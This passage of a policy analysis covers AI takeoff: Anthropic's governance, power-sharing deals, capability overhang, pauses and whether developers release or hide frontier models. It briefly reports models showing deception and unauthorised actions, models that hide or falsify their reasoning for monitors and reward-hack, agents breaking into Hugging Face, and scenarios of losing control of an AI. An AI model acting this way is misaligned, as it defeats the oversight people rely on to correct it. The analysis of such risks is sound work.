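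These rules guard against some kinds of capture. A hostile investor can't buy control of Anthropic, and no founder can cast the founders' vote alone. If the trustees thought the chief executive was misusing a model, they could install directors who would dismiss him.

Anthropic's trustees would first have to find out that executives were misusing a model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and that executives and staff decide how to train and deploy the models. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust must get advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but executives could misuse a model inside the company without transferring it. The trust's governing agreement was still secret in early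 October 2026, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how independent the trustees were.

The founders can overrule even the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Employees other than the founders get a class of share that lets them vote on only a few matters. If AI replaced most of the staff, fewer people would have that vote, so the founders might have fewer people to persuade.

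KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee currently consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Even well-informed directors might act too slowly. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a board that met every three months would face two and a half years' worth of progress between meetings.

Legal authority over a chief executive also works only if other people respect it. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but the company was worth little without its staff, who could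 threaten to leave. A developer whose AI did nearly all the work could ignore such a threat, so whoever had the passwords to the AI might win a similar dispute.

Corporate rules can do little to constrain the other possible holders of the advantage. They don't bind a government that takes over the company or a spy who copies the model's weights, and a board can't enforce them on an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

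### Agreeing to share power in advance

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the major dangers of the period, alongside takeover by AI. It argues that agreements to share power afterwards are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins, partly because nobody yet knows who will win. People behind this "veil of ignorance", as philosophers call it, have a selfish reason to choose terms they could tolerate whatever position they end up in.

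Suppose two developers each have an even chance of winning everything, and each values a share s of the future at √s, so that the first half is worth more than the second. Without an agreement, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each, so both should agree to it.

If one developer pulls ahead until it has a 90% chance of winning, its expected utility without a deal is 0.9. It would refuse an equal split but accept any share above 81%, since √0.81 = 0.9. The remaining 19% would give the weaker developer a utility of about 0.44, far better than the 0.1 it would otherwise expect. A deal is therefore still possible, though on much worse terms for the weaker developer. Once the leader is certain to win, it can get a utility of 1 by keeping everything, so it has no selfish reason to share.

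Keeping the agreement is harder than signing it. Suppose the signatories agree on an equal split, one of them wins, and the others have a probability p of catching the winner if it cheats and taking everything away from it. Cheating is then worth 1 − p and keeping the promise is worth 0.71, so a selfish winner keeps its promise only if p is above 0.29. But nobody else can stop a winner with a decisive strategic advantage, so p is close to zero. A promise alone would therefore depend on the winner's conscience. That has some value, since the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but other countries would be unwise to rely on it.

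The United States also tried to negotiate during that monopoly. In 1946 it offered to give up its atomic weapons to an international authority, but only after an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Each side thought the other's order would leave it exposed in the meantime.

An agreement about AI would be more likely to hold if it gave the other parties real control before anyone gained a decisive advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain among democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across them. Countries hosting a large share of the leader's computers could switch them off if the leader broke the agreement. Signatories could also inspect the training of a shared model to check that it served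 all of them, though they would face the same difficulty as auditors looking for hidden loyalties.

Sharing money wouldn't be enough, because a developer could promise the world most of its profits and still keep every important decision for itself. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg notes that their special share would let them keep a say over the controlling vote even if they gave away 98%.

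Shared control of data centres can also become less effective during a takeoff. If partners switch off half of the leader's chips while its software is doubling in efficiency every month, the leader can run as many copies of its AI as before about a month later. The partners would have to act early, when evidence of the leader's cheating might still be ambiguous and switching off the computers would be expensive for everyone.

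## Capability overhang and sudden jumps

Outsiders who want to stop a developer before it gets too far ahead need warning, which steady progress doesn't guarantee. Chips, methods and partial abilities can build up for years with little visible effect, until one small addition makes them all useful. People call such a stock of unused resources or abilities a capability overhang.

Research could speed up suddenly even if AI automates it at a constant rate. If AI does half of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes at most twice as fast. Suppose AI then takes over another tenth of the work every month. The limit rises to 2.5 times the old speed, then 3.3, 5 and 10, and in the fifth month people stop limiting the pace. The largest increase comes in that last month, though chips and data would still limit the pace.

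AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a similar pattern in optical cables, whose capacity rose steadily, stalled, then quickly caught up with the old trend. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at the same time, so it came late and brought a bigger improvement.

"Overhang" can refer to chips, to a model's hidden abilities, to abilities that few people use, or to progress stored up during a pause. These have different effects on when a capability arrives, when outsiders learn of it and when they can use it.

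### Chips that are ready before the software

Bostrom wrote about hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of computing hardware to powerful AI as soon as someone develops the software.

A small example of capability overhang occurred in 2012. Graphics chips had been improving for years because people bought them for video games. Three researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train a neural network to label photographs. Its error rate in the field's main contest was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The chips were already on sale, so other laboratories could adopt the method at once.

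In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg set out an argument he had developed with Carl Shulman about when the overhang would be large. If good software comes early, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the hardware its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many more copies, so an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as they can get new chips. If software is the hard part, chips will keep improving long after they are good enough to run a human-level AI. Whoever writes the program can then immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

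The first half of this argument doesn't fit current AI well. Each copy of a model needs only a small share of the chips that trained it, so a developer that used every chip it could afford for training can then run many copies. That creates an overhang even if the software came early. An overhang doesn't require idle chips either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, but a developer can move chips from other work to run the new model.

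Bostrom also thought a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the internet, or because its developers could buy more hardware. A comment on *Superintelligence 6*, another post in Grace's reading guide, objects that developers would probably have used up such easy improvements on the way to human level. This has turned out to be right about the internet, since developers have trained on so much of it that they are running short of text. It is also a good objection to buying more chips, because developers already buy as many as they can. But it doesn't apply to the chips that become free when training ends, since nobody can run copies of a model before it exists.

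A hardware overhang makes arrival sudden. The copies can work inside the developer, so disclosure and release may still come much later.

### How many copies could start work at once

Suppose a company finishes training a model that does AI research as well as a top human researcher, and the company has as much computing power for running models as OpenAI. Chan and colleagues estimate that that much computing power is enough for 10 trillion tokens a day, and that each automated researcher would use 500,000 tokens per working day. The company could then run about 20 million automated researchers. That number would be 2 million if a day's work took ten times as many tokens, or 200 million if it took a tenth as many.

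Chan and colleagues took the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which estimated in 2025 that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI tried two ways of estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work. One assumes that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute and that a model's token is as useful as a person's. The other uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people a known amount of time.

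| Basis for a day's work | Tokens generated per day | Tokens per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 10 trillion | 50,000 to 5 million | 2 million to 200 million |
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a rough figure for the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. The task-based estimates are probably the most useful because they measure what models needed to finish real work, though only work they could already do.

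Tern couldn't use its whole capacity for research without cutting off its customers. Suppose it sets aside a tenth, the new model needs ten times as much computing power per token as today's models, and a researcher's daily work takes 5 million tokens. Tern could still run 20,000 automated researchers. Frontier developers employ thousands of human researchers, so even under these pessimistic assumptions, Tern would have several times as many automated researchers as human ones.

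Tern might also have more capacity than this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 44% of its chips to run models, and some of the rest would become free when a training run ended. But the automated researchers would need many of those chips for experiments.

The workforce would keep growing as well. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the money that paid for 20,000 AI researchers would pay for 260,000 a year later.

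This would be a smaller jump than it appears from the numbers. Tern's previous model would probably have been nearly as good, and many copies of it would already have been doing most of the research. The new model would add only the abilities the old one lacked. That could still matter a great deal if the lack of those abilities had been slowing everything else down.

### Abilities that a model already has

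A finished model can often do more than its first users get out of it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" before a model's answers to arithmetic problems. The model's score on one set of problems rose from about 18% to 79%, although its weights hadn't changed.

Better tools or a little further training can bring out abilities in a similar way. Further training changes the model's weights, so it is harder to tell whether the ability was already there. If a developer gets a large improvement with a tiny fraction of the original amount of training, the model probably had most of the ability beforehand.

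A model may have a capability from the end of training that nobody, including its developer, discovers for months. If the model is already on sale, disclosure and release are both sudden, because all its customers can use the capability as soon as somebody publishes how to use it. The developer never gets to decide whether to release it. The developer could still change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. Hidden capabilities also make safety tests less reassuring, since the testers may not have found the best way to use the model.

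### Abilities that few people use

People can also know what a model does and still not use it much. The model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, and programmers could already pay to use similar models before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Its free chat window made the technology easy for everyone else to use. ChatGPT had a million users in 2022 and more than 800 million weekly users by the time OpenAI published *Ending the capability overhang*.

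According to OpenAI, many users still use only a small part of what its models can do. The company compared subscribers on the same paid plan and found that a heavy user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as the median user. Another OpenAI study found that people in the jobs most exposed to automation use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs, according to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). But even they use it for only a fraction of what it could do in theory.

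The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that this shows unused value. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he suggests that talk of a gap between what models can do and what people do with them is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need.

The adoption of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's staff provides some evidence for both views. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average worker there used less than 10% of their tokens on Codex through August 2025. Every department, including Legal and Recruiting, now uses it as its main AI tool. Staff had easy access to Codex but took months to adopt it, so some useful abilities were probably going unused. But Codex also improved during that time, and some staff may have been waiting until it was good enough.

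This kind of overhang has no effect on arrival or disclosure, and it usually softens the effects of a release. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* notes that past technologies took decades or centuries to make older ones obsolete, partly because people had to redesign whole systems around the new ones. Tom Reed's summary of an interview about slowing AI development calls the unused potential a "product overhang", and says society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if nobody trained new ones. The exception is a small change, like ChatGPT's chat window, that makes an existing ability much easier to use. A government or company could also gain on its rivals without a new model, by reorganising itself around existing ones faster than they do.

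A developer that keeps models to itself creates a separate gap, which results from its own decisions rather than users' habits.

### Whether a pause stores up progress

The fourth kind of overhang matters for policy because it provides an argument against stopping. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI, meaning AI generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one. It also claimed that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

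Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* reconstructs the argument for continuing AI research now. People could probably cope with an AI somewhat smarter than they are, and could learn from it how to handle a much smarter one, so they should want a long interval between the two. If researchers work hard now, they will find the easy software improvements, and further progress will need bigger computers, which take time to build and which other people would notice. If researchers stop, a somewhat superhuman AI could find those easy improvements itself and become far smarter without anyone noticing.

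A pause could have a similar effect through chips alone. Suppose a developer's computing power triples every year, and a two-year ban stops it from training new frontier models but lets it keep selling old ones. If it continues buying chips as before, its first training run after the ban can be nine times as large as its last run before the ban. It has the same computing power it would have had without the ban, but its training runs grow in one jump instead of in smaller steps over two years.

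If the developer's computing power grows by only 50% a year during the two-year ban, its first run afterwards can be 2.25 times as large as its last one before the ban. That is about nine months of normal growth, so the ban sets the developer back by about 15 months and the jump is much smaller.

One objection from commenters on Altman's essay was that a developer in 2023 could still greatly increase its computing power, so if powerful AI arrived very soon, a large overhang would remain. Later spending supports this objection. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, roughly 90 times as much. Computing power may be hard to expand in secret, but developers have expanded it much faster than Altman's argument allows.

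Another commenter pointed out that Altman later raised money to manufacture more AI chips, which is odd if too much computing power is the danger. This is a reason to doubt his motives, but the argument could still be right.

According to Astral Codex Ten, hurrying now probably wouldn't buy useful time later. Alignment researchers said they already had enough work with existing models, and the plan depends on companies becoming careful just when their models become most valuable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI has since moved away from expecting a sudden breakthrough and now sees AGI development as continuous. That weakens the worry about a single missing idea, but steady progress can still accumulate during a ban.

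According to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, two critics of a pause, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, worry that during a longer ban, better algorithms might eventually let people build AGI on a personal computer, and only a global police state could then enforce the ban. The essay replies that regulation hasn't had such results with other technologies, and that rules in one industry don't stop progress in all the others. This reply is weaker if AI algorithms can keep improving through experiments too small for a government to detect.

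### What happened after earlier halts

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which outside events halted a technology while the things it depended on kept improving, and the technology then caught up. It checked several hundred graphs, from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, and found no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. No car set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and large gains resumed only in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend.

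Other proposed examples of overhang fit less well. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which doesn't suggest that 13 years of better industrial methods had suddenly made it cheap, though AI Impacts couldn't find data on costs. Commenters on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* discussed the US navy between the world wars, but the other great powers' navies didn't follow the same pattern, and the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. Advocates of nuclear power think lighter regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper to build, but nobody expects them to become about a million times cheaper, as they would if the industry fully caught up with its trend from the 1960s.

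AI Impacts suggests several reasons why technologies rarely catch up:

- Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. American scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the strict guidelines that followed in 1975 still prohibited some of them.
- Investors move their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. Money can return quickly afterwards, but skilled people take longer.
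- Suppliers have less reason to improve their products if a ban removes a major customer. Racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips.

More money doesn't always bring quick progress. *Superintelligence 6* notes that funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, while several measures of the technology's progress continued in almost straight lines.

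A reader of the study objected on AI Impacts' blog that most technologies depend on research into the technology, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will get cheaper with or without a pause. The study's third reason partly answers this, since so much of the demand for chips now comes from AI. But if only training were banned, hundreds of millions of people could still use existing models, and companies would need chips to serve them. The historical record is therefore a good reason not to assume a jump after every pause, but it is weak evidence about a pause that stops training while the AI business keeps growing. If a pause also limited chip production, developers would have much less new computing power to exploit when it ended.

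### How to tell who is right

If governments did agree on a pause, several observations would show whether progress was building up behind it.

| What to watch | If progress is building up | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and new data centres | Grow about as fast as before | Slow down, with cancelled projects |
| Experiments on small models | Keep finding more efficient methods | Find fewer as staff and money leave |
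| Rules planned for the end of the pause | Allow training runs of any size | Keep some of the limits |
| First training runs afterwards | Many times larger than the last ones before | About the same size, or a little larger |
| First new models afterwards | Close to the trend from before the pause | Slightly better than the last models before it |

The evidence on chips and rules would be fairly easy to collect, and governments would have it before the pause ended. Research on small models would be harder to track, because a company could keep a better method secret until it was free to use it. We would learn much less from a pause by one company than from a general one, because that company could catch up afterwards by copying rivals that had kept going.

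A sudden arrival after a pause need not be a surprise, because everyone would know the date when training could resume, and governments could prepare for it. They could also lift the ban in stages. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how far capabilities can increase within a given period. In the two-year example, a rule that let training runs grow only threefold a year would spread the ninefold jump over two years, if every developer obeyed it.

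## Releasing, restricting or hiding a powerful model

Outsiders don't know when a developer will finish its next model, whereas everyone would know in advance when a pause was due to end. Once the model is finished, the developer decides whether to sell it, give a few partners access, use it privately or keep quiet about it. The argument's fourth premise, that the world learns of the decisive steps late or all at once, depends largely on that decision.

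### What a developer can do with a new model

A developer could release each model to all customers soon after training it, so that the public sees each advance. It could instead limit access to chosen partners, or keep the model for its own work and either disclose or hide its existence. With any of these options, it could also slow down and use some of its lead to work on security and alignment.

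| Choice | Revenue | Research speed | Theft and copying | Liability | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual public release | Highest | Slower, since customers use chips | Rivals can distil the model | Misuse by any customer | Attracts users, staff and investors, until customers do harm |
| Restricted release | Some | Slightly slower | Few outsiders can distil it | Misuse by partners | Looks careful, or like a marketing ploy |
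| Internal deployment only | From older models | Fastest | Thieves need the weights | The developer's own accidents | Good results impress people, but may also alarm them |
| Full secrecy | From older models | Fast, but fewer staff can help | Spies may not know what to look for | The same, and worse if it concealed a danger | Nothing to gain, and much to lose from a leak |
| Slowing down | Later | Slower | Lower, if security improves | Lower, if safeguards improve | Looks responsible, or like an empty gesture |

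Selling access to a model brings in revenue but uses chips that could speed up research. Suppose Tern Labs uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research. If it stopped selling, it could double its research effort. With λ at 0.8, the more cautious value from earlier, progress would be 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. But Tern would lose the income that pays for next year's chips. That may not matter to Tern if it expects to reach superintelligence in six months, but if it expects to need five years, it can hardly afford to stop selling. So a fast takeoff, when outsiders most need warning, also gives a developer the most reason to keep its chips and its best model to itself.

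Liability gives developers some reason to be careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. One problem is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion.

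### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI first held back a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had already trained and published their own copy in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement.

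OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. It ran the model on its own computers and let customers use it remotely, so it could see what they did with it and cut off anyone who abused it. This practice grew into a strategy OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases each system while it is only somewhat better than the last, learns from how people use and misuse it, and gives the public time to adjust before the next one.

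Iterative deployment gives the public warning only if the public models stay close to the internal ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. In between, it released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model, so millions of people formed their first impression of modern AI from a system OpenAI had already surpassed. The company spent much of those seven months on safety work, and the gap did no obvious harm. But if a developer waited that long during a six-month takeoff, it would reach superintelligence before it announced the model that started the takeoff.

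### The plan to ship nothing before superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with the opposite plan. The company's first product would be a safe superintelligence, and it would sell nothing before then, so that it wouldn't have to rush to satisfy customers or meet sales targets. Investors gave it about $3 billion in its first year, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending more than that on computing and infrastructure every month. A developer that sells nothing may avoid commercial pressure but still be unable to afford as many chips as its competitors.

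Sutskever has since become less attached to the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, partly because people find very powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. He said the company might abandon its "straight shot" at superintelligence if the work took a long time, but that even the straight shot would end in a gradual release. If he is right that people have to see powerful AI to take it seriously, a government briefed on an unreleased model may still not prepare for it.

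### Two models held back in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company feared criminals would misuse it. Anthropic instead gave access through Project Glasswing to about a dozen large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to some 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

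The world therefore learned of Mythos before most people could use it. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 16 June, less than ten weeks later, Anthropic had released the model after all and the White House had then shut down the company's flagship models.

Restricted release makes most sense for a model whose main danger is misuse, because partners with early access can fix weaknesses before others exploit them. This head start can't last long if rivals are only months behind. It also gives the partners, in this case picked by a company, an advantage over everyone else.

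OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved a planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

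Cancelling a model's release protects customers, but the developer can still use the model internally. A deceptive model could do more damage in the developer's own research, where it may have access to the code and data for its successors, than in chats with customers. An alignment failure is therefore at least as good a reason to limit internal use as to cancel a release.

### The gap between internal and public models

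*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and found that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The employees described systems that cheat to earn rewards in training, and that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models.

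The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the companies have published evidence of how capable the models are. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

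A published proof is unusually good evidence of a hidden model's mathematical ability, since any competent mathematician can check it without trusting the company. It reveals much less about takeoff, because it doesn't show outsiders how much of the company's AI research the model does or how soon the next model will arrive.

Outsiders have to rely on rumour when they have nothing they can check. In late November, people in the industry were saying that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic hadn't confirmed this and that some experts thought the claims were overblown or mistaken. A government that heard such a rumour during a takeoff would have to decide whether to act on it.

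Companies have good reasons to announce impressive results, because they need investors, customers and staff, who all prefer a leading company. So far this has made complete secrecy unattractive, and the employees who talked to Axios suggest that it would also be difficult. Both obstacles could weaken during a takeoff. A developer that expected to dominate the world within months would need investors less, and one whose AI did most of the research could tell far fewer people about it.

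Some insiders want the most powerful models to stay inside the companies permanently. Mills reports that customers could still benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A developer could earn money from its best model without letting anyone else use it freely, which would remove the main financial argument for general release. Such a company would resemble UberTool, an imaginary firm in Hanson's 2008 argument, which keeps its best tools to itself. Outsiders would see the company's products but might not be able to tell how good the model behind them was.

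### Publishing a score instead of a model

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published scores for its models that it had previously kept internal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admits that the scores show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing them.

The scores are for log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the score depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

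L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If the model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, L would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Lower scores are better. The quantity e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability is about 50%.

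Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they understand their models' behaviour much better. But he doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

A limit on perplexity alone would miss much of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI had made its models much better in the meantime, mostly by training them further after the initial run and teaching them to reason at length. A developer could do the same without breaking a perplexity limit.

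Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so they are hard to compare between companies. Since nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, any limit would be partly a guess.

Even so, the scores give outsiders some idea of what is coming. They show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. A company that regularly published such scores would find it harder to surprise outsiders, at least with gains from better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores.

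### Slowing down, and how much time it buys

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Current models are much more useful for that research, and he believes that even an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk.

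Amodei proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

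In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed up with actions. Some headlines ran these together, but they affect different stages of a model's life:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its weights.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
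- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research, so the delayed training run can use whatever the researchers find in the meantime. Customers might get the next model six weeks late while the company's internal research falls only days behind.

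The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff. Lifland's median estimates are that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, the corresponding delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are very uncertain. In a rougher calculation, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of models separate us from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he finds absurdly little.

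Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be better able to check, because they have access to its models.

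Anthropic has also made changes that would be harder to fake. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and according to Nolan it is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors may tolerate a short delay.

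The critics disagree with Amodei about what a company should do if its rivals won't slow down. He says stopping altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with an example in which the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60% if a rival does.

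The argument depends on how much Anthropic's participation speeds up everyone else. Let q be the chance that it gets there first. If Anthropic stops, the chance of a good outcome is 0.6. If it continues, and its presence in the race lowers everyone's odds by d, the chance is:

0.8q + 0.6(1 − q) − d = 0.6 + 0.2q − d

Continuing is better only if d is less than 0.2q. With a 40% chance of getting there first, Anthropic should stop if its participation lowers the odds by more than 8 percentage points. Mowshowitz's reply to Amodei's second essay suggests that d could be large, because a company that races to set a good example also makes its rivals race. The formula leaves out the possibility that stopping would also persuade governments to stop everyone else.

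A developer can slow down without being overtaken only for as long as its lead lasts. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

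### Arguments for and against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secret development in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He worried that if only a small group inside a company knew what its AI could do, very few alignment experts would be able to look for problems. Its members would also be working under pressure, mostly with colleagues who had already decided to go ahead. They would be making choices for everyone else, who would have no chance to object.

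A rough calculation illustrates the first concern. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and each expert team that examines it has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. Five teams inside the company would have a 41% chance of finding it between them (1 − 0.9^5), while 50 teams inside and outside would have a 99.5% chance. Real teams use similar methods and miss similar things, so the benefit would be smaller. Outside teams also need enough access to run proper tests, so announcing the model wouldn't be enough.

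*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, focuses on internal deployment. In one of its scenarios, a company uses AI to automate its research, progress speeds up out of public view, and the company loses control of the resulting AI. In another, the company keeps control but gains so much power that it can escape democratic oversight before anyone notices. Stix and colleagues point out that in other dangerous industries, rules often apply before a product goes on sale. A laboratory must take precautions with a lethal virus even if it doesn't intend to sell it. They want similar rules for internal AI, including tests before staff start using a model and limits on what it may do.

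A developer might keep a powerful model secret because criminals can use a public model and rivals can distil it. News of a breakthrough can also help rivals. The Soviet Union already had spies in the Manhattan Project, but the bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work, which removed the biggest doubt about trying to build one. Announcing an AI breakthrough may similarly persuade rivals to spend billions on reproducing it. A hostile state might even attack a developer it knew was close to superintelligence.

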